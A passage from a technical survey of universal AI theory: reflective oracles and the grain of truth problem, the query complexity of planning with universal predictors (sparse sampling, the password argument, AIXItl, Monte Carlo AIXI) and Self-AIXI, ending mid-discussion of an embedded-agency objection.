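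This follows from a lemma in the same paper. An ordinary program can guess a halting oracle's answers using the anytime algorithm for the halting problem, and any finite number of these guesses will eventually all be correct. If finitely many calls to a halting oracle were enough to learn all computable measures, an ordinary program could use guesses instead and still settle on a correct measure, which is impossible. The learner has to keep calling the oracle because, as the data grow, it keeps meeting new computations that might be either slow or stuck.

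These results don't cover planning, because each guarantee concerns only the sequence the learner actually observes, and an agent has to evaluate actions it may never take.

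## Reflective oracles: when choosing is no harder than predicting

AIXI assumes that its environment is lower semicomputable, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it cannot model another AIXI. Suppose its percepts include the actions of a second AIXI. If some lower semicomputable environment gave those actions probability 1, a program could compute them by approximating the probability of each action from below until one passed one half. No program can compute AIXI's actions, so no such environment exists. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, regard this as a failure to describe real agents, which are never more powerful than the world they are part of. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), even the near-optimal version of AIXI, which accepts a small loss, is outside AIXI's hypotheses, because it is limit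 computable but not lower semicomputable.

A stronger oracle does not remove the mismatch, because the opponents may have that oracle too. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that, for every deterministic oracle, the best predictor for the larger class that includes these opponents again makes forecasts that a program with the oracle can only approximate in the limit.

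### Questions about programs that use the oracle

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this regress with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A query consists of a program T, with its input, and a rational threshold p between 0 and 1. It asks, roughly, whether T outputs 1 with a probability above p. T may toss coins and may call the same oracle. Let P(1) and P(0) be the probabilities that T outputs 1 and 0 when it runs with this oracle. The oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every query:

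- If P(1) > p, the answer is 1.
- If P(0) > 1 − p, the answer is 0.
- Otherwise the answer may be 0 or 1, or random with any probabilities.

For example, suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.5 and 0 for thresholds above 0.7, and it may give either answer in between. If T always halts with a 0 or a 1, the oracle has this choice only when the threshold p equals P(1).

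A program can query the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and output the opposite of the answer. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were below 1/2, the first rule would force r to be 1, and if r were above 1/2, the second rule would force it to be 0. So r must be 1/2, where neither rule applies. With p = 0.7, r must be 0.3. A deterministic oracle has no consistent answer in either case, because r would have to be 0 or 1.

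Repeated queries don't bring the contradiction back. Each call returns an independent random answer, so the program can only estimate r, and its output probability still varies continuously with r. For example, if the program makes three calls with a threshold of 0.7 and outputs the opposite of the majority answer, the consistent value of r is about 0.36.

### Existence and approximation

For a single program of this kind, a consistent r exists because the output probability falls continuously from 1 to 0 as r rises, and so crosses the threshold somewhere. Handling all programs at once takes a fixed-point theorem. Fallenstein and colleagues describe a candidate oracle by two infinite lists, one with the probability of answering 1 to each query and one with the probability that each program outputs 1. They then define the acceptable revisions of any such pair of lists:

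- The revised answer to a query is 1 if the program's listed probability is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 if the two are equal.
- The revised probability of a program is the average of the listed probabilities after its next step, weighted by the coin toss or by the listed answer of the oracle. A program that halts with a 1 or a 0 gets that number.

A pair that is an acceptable revision of itself describes a reflective oracle. Such a pair exists by an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, a standard tool for proving that games have equilibria. The theorem requires that averages and limits of acceptable revisions are themselves acceptable. Both conditions hold because the oracle's answer is unconstrained at the threshold.

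This proof doesn't show how to find the oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs one that is limit computable. The construction lists all queries. At level k, a partial oracle assigns each of the first k queries an answer probability that is a multiple of 2^(−k). A program can check this partial oracle in finite time by running the programs in those queries for k steps each and looking for violations of the two rules. The check underestimates output probabilities slightly, so that rounding never rules out a correct oracle.

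The search then looks for a valid partial oracle at level k + 1 whose answers to the same queries differ from the current ones by at most 2^(−k−1). If none exists, it backtracks. Rounding a true reflective oracle gives a path that never fails, and each level has finitely many candidates, so the search returns to each level only finitely often and its answers converge.

The limit-computable reflective oracle is strictly weaker than a halting oracle. A program with a halting oracle can compute the reflective oracle's answer probabilities to any accuracy, but a program with the reflective oracle cannot decide halting. If it could, it could also compute those probabilities, because they are limit computable. A program could then calculate, without any randomness, how the reflective oracle answers a query about itself, and do the opposite.

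### One comparison, one query

Suppose an agent has to choose between α and β in an environment that is a probability measure, and that a program with the oracle can compute the environment's forecasts to any accuracy. Such a program can then compute the value of each action to any accuracy too, but it can't recognise a tie. The agent therefore uses the oracle for the comparison:

1. It writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability ½ · (1 + value of α − value of β), and otherwise outputs 0.
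2. It queries the oracle about E with the threshold 1/2.
3. It chooses α if the answer is 1 and β if the answer is 0.

If α has value 0.60 and β has value 0.57, E outputs 1 with probability 0.515, so the oracle must answer 1. If the values are swapped, the probability is 0.485 and the oracle must answer 0. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give either answer, but then both actions are optimal.

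E can produce the required probability even though it can only estimate the two values. It draws the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1, one at a time, and refines its estimate of the probability until the number is definitely above or below that probability. With probability 1, this takes finitely many steps.

Leike and colleagues use this method to prove that every environment in their class has an optimal policy that a program with the oracle can follow. The policy is exactly optimal, so it doesn't accumulate small losses over time. Choosing between two actions whose values differ by 2^(−1000) takes no more queries than if they differed by 0.03. When actions tie, the policy may choose at random. Deterministic optimal policies also exist, but a program with the oracle typically can't compute them.

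With more than two actions, Fallenstein and colleagues compare each new action with the best one so far, which takes 999 queries for 1,000 actions. One could also compare the best value in one half of the actions with the best value in the other, keep the half with the higher value, and repeat, which takes 10 queries. Either way, the agent never runs the programs it writes. Running E would mean searching through the possible futures and calling the oracle many more times.

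Computing AIXI's exact choice under W can require much more than this weak oracle. The reflective agent needs less because it solves a different problem, in which every environment is a measure that a program with access to the oracle can compute. The oracle turns semimeasures into such measures.

### Completing semimeasures

For the program T that sometimes runs forever, the oracle's answers change from 1 to 0 somewhere between the thresholds 0.5 and 0.7. Without running T, a program can find a crossover point q to within 0.01 by bisection, using seven queries. The completed probabilities, q for a 1 and 1 − q for a 0, add up to 1.

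Under Leike and colleagues' definition, the oracle's answers may be random throughout the free range, so two searches can end at different points, and the completed probability is the average end point. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) requires a single crossover point for each program and input and allows random answers only at that point. It also extends the definition to more than two symbols.

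Completion doesn't change a program that always halts with a valid output. Every program now defines a measure, so an algorithm can list the measures in the class by listing the programs. No algorithm can list all the computable measures and nothing else. The class also contains its own universal mixture, which dominates every other member, as M does in its class. Leike and colleagues construct the mixture using a program that refers to its own completed probabilities for the history so far. A program with the oracle can compute the mixture's forecasts to any accuracy, which no ordinary program can do for M's forecasts.

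Because the predictor is in its own class, a hypothesis can copy some of the predictor's forecasts and change others. Kusum uses such hypotheses to prove that the predictor learns partial patterns, such as every second bit repeating the one before it, even if no program generates the other bits, whereas M can fail on such sequences. In this example, the hypothesis predicts each repeated bit with certainty and copies the predictor's forecasts for the other bits. Because this hypothesis is in the reflective class, the predictor's total logarithmic loss can exceed that of the hypothesis by at most a constant.

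Completion also makes the value functions V and W equal, because a completed environment never ends. Wyeth and colleagues can therefore define value by the iterative formula and still use the recursive equation.

However, the oracle now determines where the missing probability goes. In an earlier example, α gave a reward of 1 and then the environment ended. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and so on, V was 0 and W was 0.5. After completion, both equal 0.5 plus half the average discounted reward that the oracle assigns to the later steps, so they can be anything from 0.5 to 1. A programmer who wants an ending to count as death has to make the program output a reward of 0 forever, and no program can do this in every case where it would otherwise get stuck. The oracle's policy is optimal for the completed environment, so it doesn't contradict the hardness results for semimeasures.

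### The grain of truth problem

The reflective class can contain environments with other agents of the same kind, which makes it useful in game theory. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, each choosing the best response to their beliefs about the others. They proved that if these beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Kalai and Lehrer called this positive probability a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

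Small classes that contain their own best responses are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class consists of the strategies that cooperate until a fixed step or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. But Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last action, breaks this property.

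They show that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form a much larger class of this kind. It contains all computable policies and the best responses to every lower semicomputable prior over the class. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2016 paper, say that its formulation and proof of a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem were not fully correct, and they supply a solution. They also apply the construction to agents that predict their own actions.

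The table gives their main results for computable games. They assume finitely many actions and percepts, rewards between 0 and 1, discount weights whose remaining total is computable at every step, and one reflective oracle that all the players share.

| What the players know | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's strategies | Best response | There is a Nash equilibrium in which every strategy is computable with the oracle. |
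| A repeated game with observable actions, and their own payoffs | Best response to a universal mixture of strategies for each opponent | With probability 1, play eventually stays close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. |
| Neither the game nor the other players | Thompson sampling | The probability that a player's policy is within ε of the best response tends to 1. |

In Thompson sampling, the agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The initial weights must be computable and add up to exactly 1, since otherwise a draw might never produce an environment. If the oracle is limit computable, so are the resulting policies.

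The third case needs this extra exploration because agents that simply maximise expected reward can get stuck. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies, where one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the first player repeats the pattern α, α, β and the second always plays α. The first wins two thirds of the time and the second one third, and either could do better. But each player's prior gives a high probability to never receiving reward again after any deviation, so neither experiments, even though both priors contain a grain of truth.

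Several impossibility theorems seem to rule out such a class, but one of them, by John Nachbar, does not apply to the reflective class. The theorem assumes that for every random policy in a class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that uses only actions to which the random one gives at least some fixed probability. The reflective class violates this assumption because it contains a policy that, at step t, queries the oracle about the t-th program and does the opposite. This policy eventually differs from every deterministic policy in the class.

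Another theorem, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, shows that players fail to learn to predict each other if the payoffs include small random perturbations drawn from a continuous range. Perfectly rational players randomise only when two actions tie exactly, and the perturbations almost always break such ties. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it excludes arbitrary real perturbations, and that the oracle can complete the players' beliefs in a way that makes two actions exactly equal in value. These ties allow the players to randomise, although ties also make exact choice hard for AIXI.

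### Many oracles and no stopping time

More than one oracle satisfies the rules, and the same programs can behave differently with different oracles. Suppose two players each receive 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Both choosing α, both choosing β and both tossing a fair coin are all Nash equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, there is a reflective oracle with which their agents play it. The oracle alone therefore determines whether these two agents always coordinate or fail half the time.

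The players must also share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for players in general. They consider it more plausible for a single agent's beliefs about itself and its environment, and perhaps for members of a common culture.

Some reflective oracles are not limit computable. Wyeth and colleagues note that an oracle may assign any output probabilities to a program that never halts, so every measure is computable with some reflective oracle. For example, one oracle could encode the answer to every halting question in these probabilities.

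The search for the limit-computable oracle is hard to stop safely because no program can determine in general whether it has settled. On the path where it finally settles, every answer at level k is within 2^(−k) of its limit. Level 10 alone has about 10³⁰ possible partial oracles, and the check at that level runs each program for only ten steps. A program such as E, which compares two long plans, may need millions of steps to produce any output. Until the search reaches a level that high, neither rule restricts the answer to the agent's query, so stopping earlier could leave the agent with an arbitrary action.

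## How many predictions a search over action sequences takes

A reflective oracle can compare two actions in one query because the agent can ask it about a program that contains a whole search. An ordinary predictor only forecasts what follows particular actions, so the agent has to do the search itself. Suppose each forecast is exact and takes no computation, so we count only the number of forecasts. That number depends on how much the agent can ask in one query.

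### Four kinds of query

| Query | What the agent supplies | What the predictor returns |
|---|---|---|
| String probability | a history, further actions and further percepts | the probability of those percepts, given the actions |
| Next-symbol probabilities | a history and one action | a probability for each possible next percept |
| Sample | a history and one action | one percept, drawn at random with those probabilities |
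| Event probability | a history, a policy and a condition on the future | the probability that the condition is met under the policy |

The first two kinds of query are almost interchangeable, because a forecast is a ratio of two string probabilities and a string's probability is a product of forecasts. An agent can therefore compute the probability of a 20-step future from 20 next-symbol queries, or a forecast over four percepts from five string queries.

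Samples carry less information than next-symbol probabilities. The agent can produce a sample from one next-symbol query and a random number, but it needs many samples to estimate a probability. Estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 samples, and an outcome with probability 2^(−40) will almost certainly not appear in the first million.

An event query can replace many string queries. With four possible percepts, the event "the reward at step 20 is 1" may include hundreds of billions of percept strings. If rewards are 0 or 1, the value of a policy over 20 steps is a weighted sum of the probabilities that the reward is 1 at each step, so 20 event queries are enough to evaluate the policy, regardless of the number of percepts. The agent must still choose which policies to evaluate.

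### Full search

A direct calculation of AIXI's choice evaluates every complete future. With |A| actions, |E| percepts and m steps, this takes (|A||E|)^m string queries. Hutter gives this count, as does *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009). Two actions, four percepts and 20 steps make 8²⁰ = 2⁶⁰ futures, or about 10¹⁸. Even if predictions took no time, a computer adding up a billion futures per second would take 37 years, and a 21st step would increase this to almost 300.

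Next-symbol queries help only a little. One query gives the probabilities of all four percepts after an action, and the agent can reuse the answers for futures that begin the same way. The search still takes 2 · (8²⁰ − 1)/7 queries, or about 3.3 × 10¹⁷.

This example has only 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different action sequences. An agent that commits to a fixed sequence could evaluate each one with 20 event queries and find the best with about 21 million queries. But a fixed sequence can be much worse than a policy that reacts to percepts. Suppose each percept shows a fresh random bit, and the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its next action matches that bit. A policy that copies each bit gets 1 at every step after the first, while every fixed sequence gets an average of one half per step.

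The agent can partly fix this by planning a new sequence after each percept. This works perfectly in the matching task, because the agent has always seen the bit before it acts. It fails in the two-step example from the first section, where the best policy starts with B but the best fixed sequence is A twice. The agent starts with A, so it never gets the information B would have provided, and replanning can't recover it.

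Full search works backwards from the end and picks the best action after each history separately. This takes far less computation than listing all the reactive policies, which would be infeasible. A policy for 20 steps must specify an action for every string of up to 19 percepts, which makes about 3.7 × 10¹¹ choices. The number of policies is 2 to that power, which has about 110 billion digits.

The number of steps depends on the discounting. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, full search over the effective horizon of 44 steps takes about 5 × 10³⁹ string queries. Ignoring the rounding in the horizon formula, log ε / log γ, we can write the count for any γ and ε as

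(|A||E|)^m = (1/ε)^(ln(|A||E|) / ln(1/γ)).

For γ = 0.9 and eight combinations of action and percept, the exponent of 1/ε is 19.7, so halving the permitted error multiplies the number of queries by nearly 900,000. For γ = 0.99, the exponent is about 207. The number of queries is therefore polynomial in 1/ε for a fixed γ, though of very high degree, and exponential in the horizon as γ approaches 1.

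### Sparse sampling

An agent with a camera can't do a full search, even over one step, because it would have to average over every possible image, and an image of a million black or white pixels has 2^1,000,000 possible values. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) shows that an agent can plan near-optimally by averaging over a sample of outcomes instead.

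A Markov decision process is an environment whose next state depends, apart from chance, only on the current state and action. The planner has a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns the reward and a randomly drawn next state. To estimate the value of an action, the planner does the following:

1. It draws C next states from the simulator.
2. It estimates the value of each one by repeating the procedure there for every action and taking the highest result.
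3. It averages the C values, multiplies the average by γ, and adds the immediate reward.

The repetition stops at depth H, where the planner sets all values to zero. With k actions, each state in the resulting tree has kC successors, so the number of calls is of order (kC)^H.

The planner needs only the average of one bounded number under the distribution over 2^1,000,000 images, and it can estimate that average from C samples even though they are too few to describe the distribution itself. The error of the estimate depends on C and the range of values but not on the number of states, so the method can be applied in AIXI's setting, where every history counts as a separate state. Errors from deeper levels also shrink, because they are multiplied by γ at each step towards the root.

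For rewards of at most 1, Kearns and colleagues prove that the resulting policy loses at most ε in total discounted reward if

λ = ε(1 − γ)²/4,

H = log(λ(1 − γ)) / log γ, rounded up,

C = (2H · ln(kH/(λ(1 − γ))²) + ln(1/λ)) / (λ(1 − γ))².

Values here are plain discounted sums, which can be as high as 1/(1 − γ). For two actions, γ = 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 (1% of the maximum value), the formulas give H = 101 and C of about 8.6 × 10¹². The bound on the number of calls is roughly 10¹³³⁷.

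This is far worse than the 5 × 10³⁹ queries for full search with four percepts. The formulas guarantee success in the worst case, so a much smaller C may work in practice, but sampling can save queries only if C is smaller than the number of percepts. The advantage of sampling is that its bound stays the same for the million-pixel camera.

Kearns and colleagues suggest two improvements. Taking fewer samples far from the root, where errors matter less, reduces the running time to about its square root. The planner can also merge branches at the same depth that reach the same state. If an agent treats every history as a separate state, no two branches reach the same state, so it can merge branches only if it can recognise that two histories lead to the same future.

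The number of samples grows much more slowly with the horizon if the planner can list all the states and sample from each. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it is then of order |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ε²), where |S| is the number of states. For 1,000 states and the values above, this is 2 × 10⁸, up to a constant factor. If γ rises to 0.99 and the permitted loss stays at 1% of the maximum, the number of samples grows tenfold. An agent with a universal predictor doesn't have such a list, and if it treats histories as states, the number of states grows exponentially with the horizon.

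### The password argument

No search method can avoid an exponential number of predictions in general. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and the environment has a uniformly random password of m bits. Every percept before step m is blank. If the agent's first m actions match the password, it gets reward 1 at step m and at every later step. Otherwise it never gets any reward.

A planner can test a full sequence by asking whether a reward would follow. Each failed test eliminates one password and leaves the others equally likely. Whatever order the planner uses, the correct password is therefore equally likely to be the first one it tries, the second, and so on up to the last. The average number of tests is

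(1 + 2 + … + 2^m) / 2^m = (2^m + 1)/2.

For m = 20, the average is about 524,000 tests. A random order doesn't help, since every order has the same average. A planner that stops after q tests and guesses succeeds with probability at most (q + 1)/2^m.

Having to choose only the first action now reduces the number of tests only a little. The fastest way to determine the first bit for certain is to test passwords that begin with 0 until one works or none are left. This takes an average of 3/8 × 2^m tests, or about 393,000 for m = 20. Half the time, the agent then knows the whole password. Otherwise, 2^(m−1) candidates remain.

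Discounting doesn't remove the problem either. With γ = 0.9, the rewards from a 44-step password make up 1.08% of the total weight, so an agent with ε = 0.01 can't ignore them. Finding the password takes 8.8 × 10¹² tests on average.

Kearns and colleagues use essentially this construction, with a reward at one random leaf of a binary tree. They prove that any planner that relies on a simulator and is near-optimal in every Markov decision process must make at least on the order of 2^H simulator calls on some process, where H = log ε / log γ. This lower bound is polynomial in 1/ε for a fixed γ, while their upper bound grows faster than any power of 1/ε. They leave open how much of that gap a better algorithm or a better proof could close.

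Their theorem is about samples, but exact probabilities are no more useful here because the environment is deterministic. Every probability is 0 or 1, so a single sample reveals it. The argument therefore covers three of the four kinds of query: string probabilities, next-symbol probabilities and samples. Each such query is about one sequence of actions and reveals nothing unless that sequence is m actions long.

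For event probabilities, the number of queries needed depends on which policies the agent may ask about. A deterministic policy produces only one action sequence when all percepts are blank, so an event query about it tests one password. Suppose instead that the agent may ask for the exact probability of a reward when the first action is 0 and coin tosses determine the rest. That probability is 2^(−(m−1)) if the password begins with 0, and zero otherwise. This one query reveals the password's first bit, so the argument that each query tests only one password no longer applies.

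The password argument also fails if the agent can query the Solomonoff predictor M on strings that have nothing to do with its own future. An exact M can be used to answer halting questions, and an agent with a halting oracle can choose between two actions in only a few dozen calls. The argument applies to an agent that uses M in the ordinary way, to forecast the results of particular actions.

Testing sequences with a universal predictor helps only if the history contains information about the password. Otherwise, every sequence looks about equally unpromising, and the agent can only guess. The argument applies when the history determines the password without stating it. For example, the agent might have seen the source code of the program that checks passwords, along with good evidence that the agent's rewards depend on that program. The predictor would then assign the reward a probability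 near 1 after the correct sequence and near 0 after any other, but the agent would still have to find the correct sequence.

A search can need fewer predictions when the environment has more structure. In *Graph Sparse Sampling*, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026) prove a bound that is polynomial in the horizon under several conditions, including that different actions lead to sufficiently overlapping sets of next states. Changing the objective can also reduce the number of predictions. In the experiments in *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (2026), a planner with a strong bonus for random behaviour needs far fewer simulator calls than sparse sampling, but this advantage disappears when the bonus is weak.

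### Planning from a complete description

The password environment is hard only for a planner that has no access to its description. A complete description for a 20-bit password needs only 22 states, one for each number of correct actions from 0 to 20 and one for failure. Given a table of these states and the transitions between them, a planner can work backwards from the rewarded state, recovering one bit of the password at each step. Without the table, a planner with only a sampler could still find the password in at most 20 queries if the percepts showed whether each action was correct.

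This agrees with what is known about planning from explicit tables. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman cite a 1987 result by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis that finding an optimal policy for a fully observed Markov decision process is P-complete. This means that an algorithm can find one in time polynomial in the size of the tables, and that the problem is among the hardest that polynomial time can solve. For 1,000 states, two actions and 44 steps, working backwards takes 88,000 averages.

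Planning is harder if the agent sees only percepts that depend on a hidden state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, even when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest ones that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. All known algorithms for them take more than polynomial time in the worst case, although nobody has proved that this is unavoidable. The password bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but it applies only to planners that can't read the description.

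An agent with a universal predictor faces both difficulties. It sees percepts rather than states, and its predictor returns forecasts instead of tables.

### Choosing from a short list

Planning takes far fewer predictions if the agent only has to find the best of a few candidate policies. To evaluate a policy, the agent samples futures in which it follows that policy and averages their total discounted rewards. If each future's total is between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the average over n independent futures differs from the policy's value by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²).

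With N candidates, the probability that at least one average is off by more than ε is at most N times as large. To keep this probability below δ, the agent needs

n = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

futures for each candidate. For N = 100 and ε = δ = 0.05, this is ln 4,000 / 0.005, or about 1,660 each. With a probability of at least 95%, all 100 estimates are then within 0.05 of the true values. The candidate with the highest average is therefore at most 0.1 worse than the best one on the list.

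Each future takes one sample per step. The whole comparison takes about 7.3 million samples with a 44-step horizon and 76 million with a 459-step horizon. The number of samples grows linearly with the horizon and doesn't depend on the number of possible percepts. The candidates may react to percepts in any way.

The guarantee covers only the policies on the list, so it doesn't conflict with the password argument. For a 20-bit password, a list of 100 policies has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the right one. If the list doesn't include it, all the estimates will correctly be zero.

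For a longer list, the agent can reuse its samples. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng) builds trees in which every node has one sampled successor for each action. Any deterministic policy follows a single path through each tree, so one tree provides one sampled future for every policy. The number of trees needed grows with log N, whereas sampling each policy separately takes a number of futures roughly proportional to N.

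A tree for two actions and a horizon of H steps has on the order of 2^H nodes. With a horizon of 10 steps and 10,000 policies, building one tree takes 2,046 simulator calls, while sampling a separate future for each policy takes 100,000. With a horizon of 44 steps, the tree takes about 3.5 × 10¹³ calls, and separate sampling takes far fewer. The planner can instead add nodes to the tree only when a policy under evaluation reaches them. Reuse then saves samples only to the extent that policies begin with the same actions.

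The same method works for some infinite classes of policies. The number of trees then depends on the class's VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of choices its policies can produce. For policies that choose between two actions by comparing a weighted sum of the current observations with a threshold, the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters.

### AIXItl

The list could also contain every program up to a certain length. Hutter's AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, selects from all programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per action.

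Hutter first considers a simpler design, which replaces the universal mixture with a mixture of environments with the same limits on length and time. This makes the forecasts computable, but the agent still searches over futures, so the computing time is still proportional to (|A||E|)^m. He proves that this agent takes about 2^l times as long as a brute-force planner for one of those environments, then dismisses the result as uninteresting. In chess, for example, the result guarantees only that the agent is better than brute-force players, which play poorly at any reasonable speed.

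In AIXItl, each program outputs an action together with a claim about how much reward it expects. A program could exaggerate, so AIXItl accepts only programs that come with a proof that they never overrate themselves. More precisely, the claim must never exceed the program's true expected reward under the universal mixture. The agent works as follows:

1. Before it starts, it checks every string of a fixed length l_P to see whether it is a valid proof of this kind, and keeps the programs for which it finds one.
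2. At each step, it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps and sets the claim of any program that doesn't finish to zero.
3. It takes the action suggested by the program with the highest claim.

AIXItl takes time of order t · 2^l to choose each action, after an initial search through proofs that takes time of order l_P² · 2^(l_P). The horizon no longer appears in the exponent, and AIXItl makes no calls to a predictor. Whether the rewards are 20 steps away or 10,000, for l = 60 it runs up to 2⁶⁰ programs, which is the number of futures in the 20-step example. However, a 60-bit program can't do much, and for l = 1,000 the number of programs rises to about 10³⁰¹.

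The proofs are possible because the expected reward under the mixture, before dividing by the probability of the history, can be approximated from below. A program can run this approximation for a fixed time and report the resulting estimate, which is never too high. With enough time, such programs can get as close as desired to AIXI's value.

Hutter's optimality theorem guarantees only that AIXItl claims at least as much reward as any program within the limits whose claims have a short enough proof. It does not compare the rewards the agents actually receive. Hutter lists further limitations. A good program may take too long to justify its actions, or its claims may be true but have no short proof. A program may also have to continue a plan that a different program started, like a chess player who takes over someone else's game. And since the proofs are typically much longer than the programs,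 the initial search usually takes far longer than all the later steps combined.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

Veness and colleagues gave up universality to build an agent that could run on real computers. They describe it as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. It uses a mixture of much simpler models instead of the universal mixture, and selective sampling instead of full search.

The models are prediction suffix trees, which forecast the next bit from the most recent bits of the history. For example, a tree might use one probability whenever the last bit was 1, but two different ones after a 0, depending on the bit before it. At each leaf, the agent estimates the probability of a 1 as (b + ½)/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of 0s and 1s it has seen in that situation. After three 0s and seven 1s, the estimate is 7.5/11, or about 0.68. The agent encodes each percept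 as several bits and predicts them one at a time. The history also includes the agent's actions, but the agent doesn't predict those.

The mixture includes all trees up to a maximum depth D and gives larger trees less weight, in the spirit of Solomonoff's prior. There are 458,330 tree shapes for D = 5 and about 2 × 10¹¹ for D = 6, but context tree weighting avoids going through them one by one. As *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) explains, the probability at each node is the average of two numbers: the probability of the relevant bits if the tree stops there, and the product of the probabilities at the node's two children if it splits. An update for one bit changes only the nodes on one path, so it takes time proportional to D. But because the trees have limited depth, no model in the mixture can use a pattern that depends on anything more than D bits back.

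The search method, ρUCT, adapts an algorithm that had worked well in computer Go. It samples one future at a time and keeps an average result for every history and action it has tried. At a history h that it has visited T(h) times, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

average result + c · √(ln T(h) / T(ha)),

where T(ha) is the number of times it has tried a there, c is a constant, and the results are scaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose α has an average of 0.6 after 90 tries, β has an average of 0.5 after 10, and c is 0.5. The scores are 0.71 and 0.84, so the search tries β next, because its average is less certain. When the search reaches a history that it hasn't visited before, it chooses actions at random up to the horizon, then updates the averages along the path.

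Each simulated future takes at most one sample per step, so 1,000 simulations over 20 steps take at most 20,000 samples. The agent can stop at any time and use the best action found so far. Veness and colleagues report encouraging results in various random and partly observed environments, and note that the selective search allows a much longer horizon in practice than full search.

They also point out that, with a suitable constant c, the estimates converge to the true values as the number of simulations grows. But convergence gives no useful limit on how many simulations a given task needs. In the password environment, every average stays at zero until a simulated future happens to contain the entire password, so until then the search can't use the averages to choose between actions. For a 20-bit password, the expected number of simulations needed is in the hundreds of thousands.

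## Getting a plan with fewer queries

Full search needs so many predictions because the agent maximizes over its own action at every later step. It can avoid this maximization, for example by predicting its later actions, choosing them by coin toss or copying a demonstrator. It can also treat the search as a computation and use an exact predictor to carry it out. These methods take far fewer queries, but they fail in some environments or need an unrealistically accurate predictor.

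### Predicting one's own later actions

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent called Self-AIXI, which predicts its later actions instead of planning them. It has two mixtures. The mixture ξ gives probabilities for percepts, as in AIXI. The mixture ζ combines a class of policies and gives probabilities for the agent's own actions:

ζ(action | history) = Σ ω(π | history) · π(action | history).

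The weight ω(π | history) rises when the policy π gave a high probability to the actions that the agent took. At each step, the agent calculates the expected reward of taking each available action and then behaving as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Since the agent maximizes only once, it can estimate these values by sampling complete futures, drawing percepts from ξ and later actions from ζ. By Hoeffding's inequality, sampling 877 futures for each of two actions puts both estimates within 0.05 of the true values with probability at least 95%. This takes about 153,000 samples over a 44-step horizon and 1.6 million over 459 steps. Full search over 44 steps with four possible percepts takes about 5 × 10³⁹ string queries.

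At first, ζ may predict that the agent will act poorly later, which makes the estimated values too low. But the agent's choice is at least as good as what ζ predicted, and it becomes part of the history from which ζ learns. Later estimates therefore reflect any improvement, and the next choice can build on it. Catt and colleagues compare this with MuZero, a program that learns to predict the good actions its search finds. They also tested a small version of Self-AIXI, with context tree weighting as the predictor and Monte Carlo tree search for the values. It did better than a similar approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

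Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that Self-AIXI's expected reward under ξ converges to AIXI's, on average over the histories that Self-AIXI produces. One of the theorem's two assumptions is that the class of policies in ζ includes Self-AIXI's own policy. They don't construct such a class, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that reflective oracles provide one.

The other assumption, which Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy", is harder to justify. If ζ covers the agent's policy, its predictions converge to the agent's actual choices. The best action is then almost always the one ζ predicts, so changing a single action gains less than a small amount β. To conclude that the whole policy is nearly optimal, we need a limit on how much the agent could gain by changing several actions together.

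The shortfall after a history is the optimal value minus the value of behaving as ζ predicts. The proof requires that, from some time on, the expected shortfall after the worst action is at most 1 + α times that after the agent's own action, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. The total shortfall is then below β/(1 − γ(1 + α)), which tends to zero as β does. For γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, this bound is about 18β. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic classes of environments.

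### The swimmer who doesn't trust itself

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) objects that this assumption nearly assumes the conclusion, and gives an example from a commentator called Diffractor. An agent on an island wants to reach another island, but would much rather stay where it is than drown. It is an excellent swimmer, so it should jump in and swim. But once in the water, it could also choose to sink.

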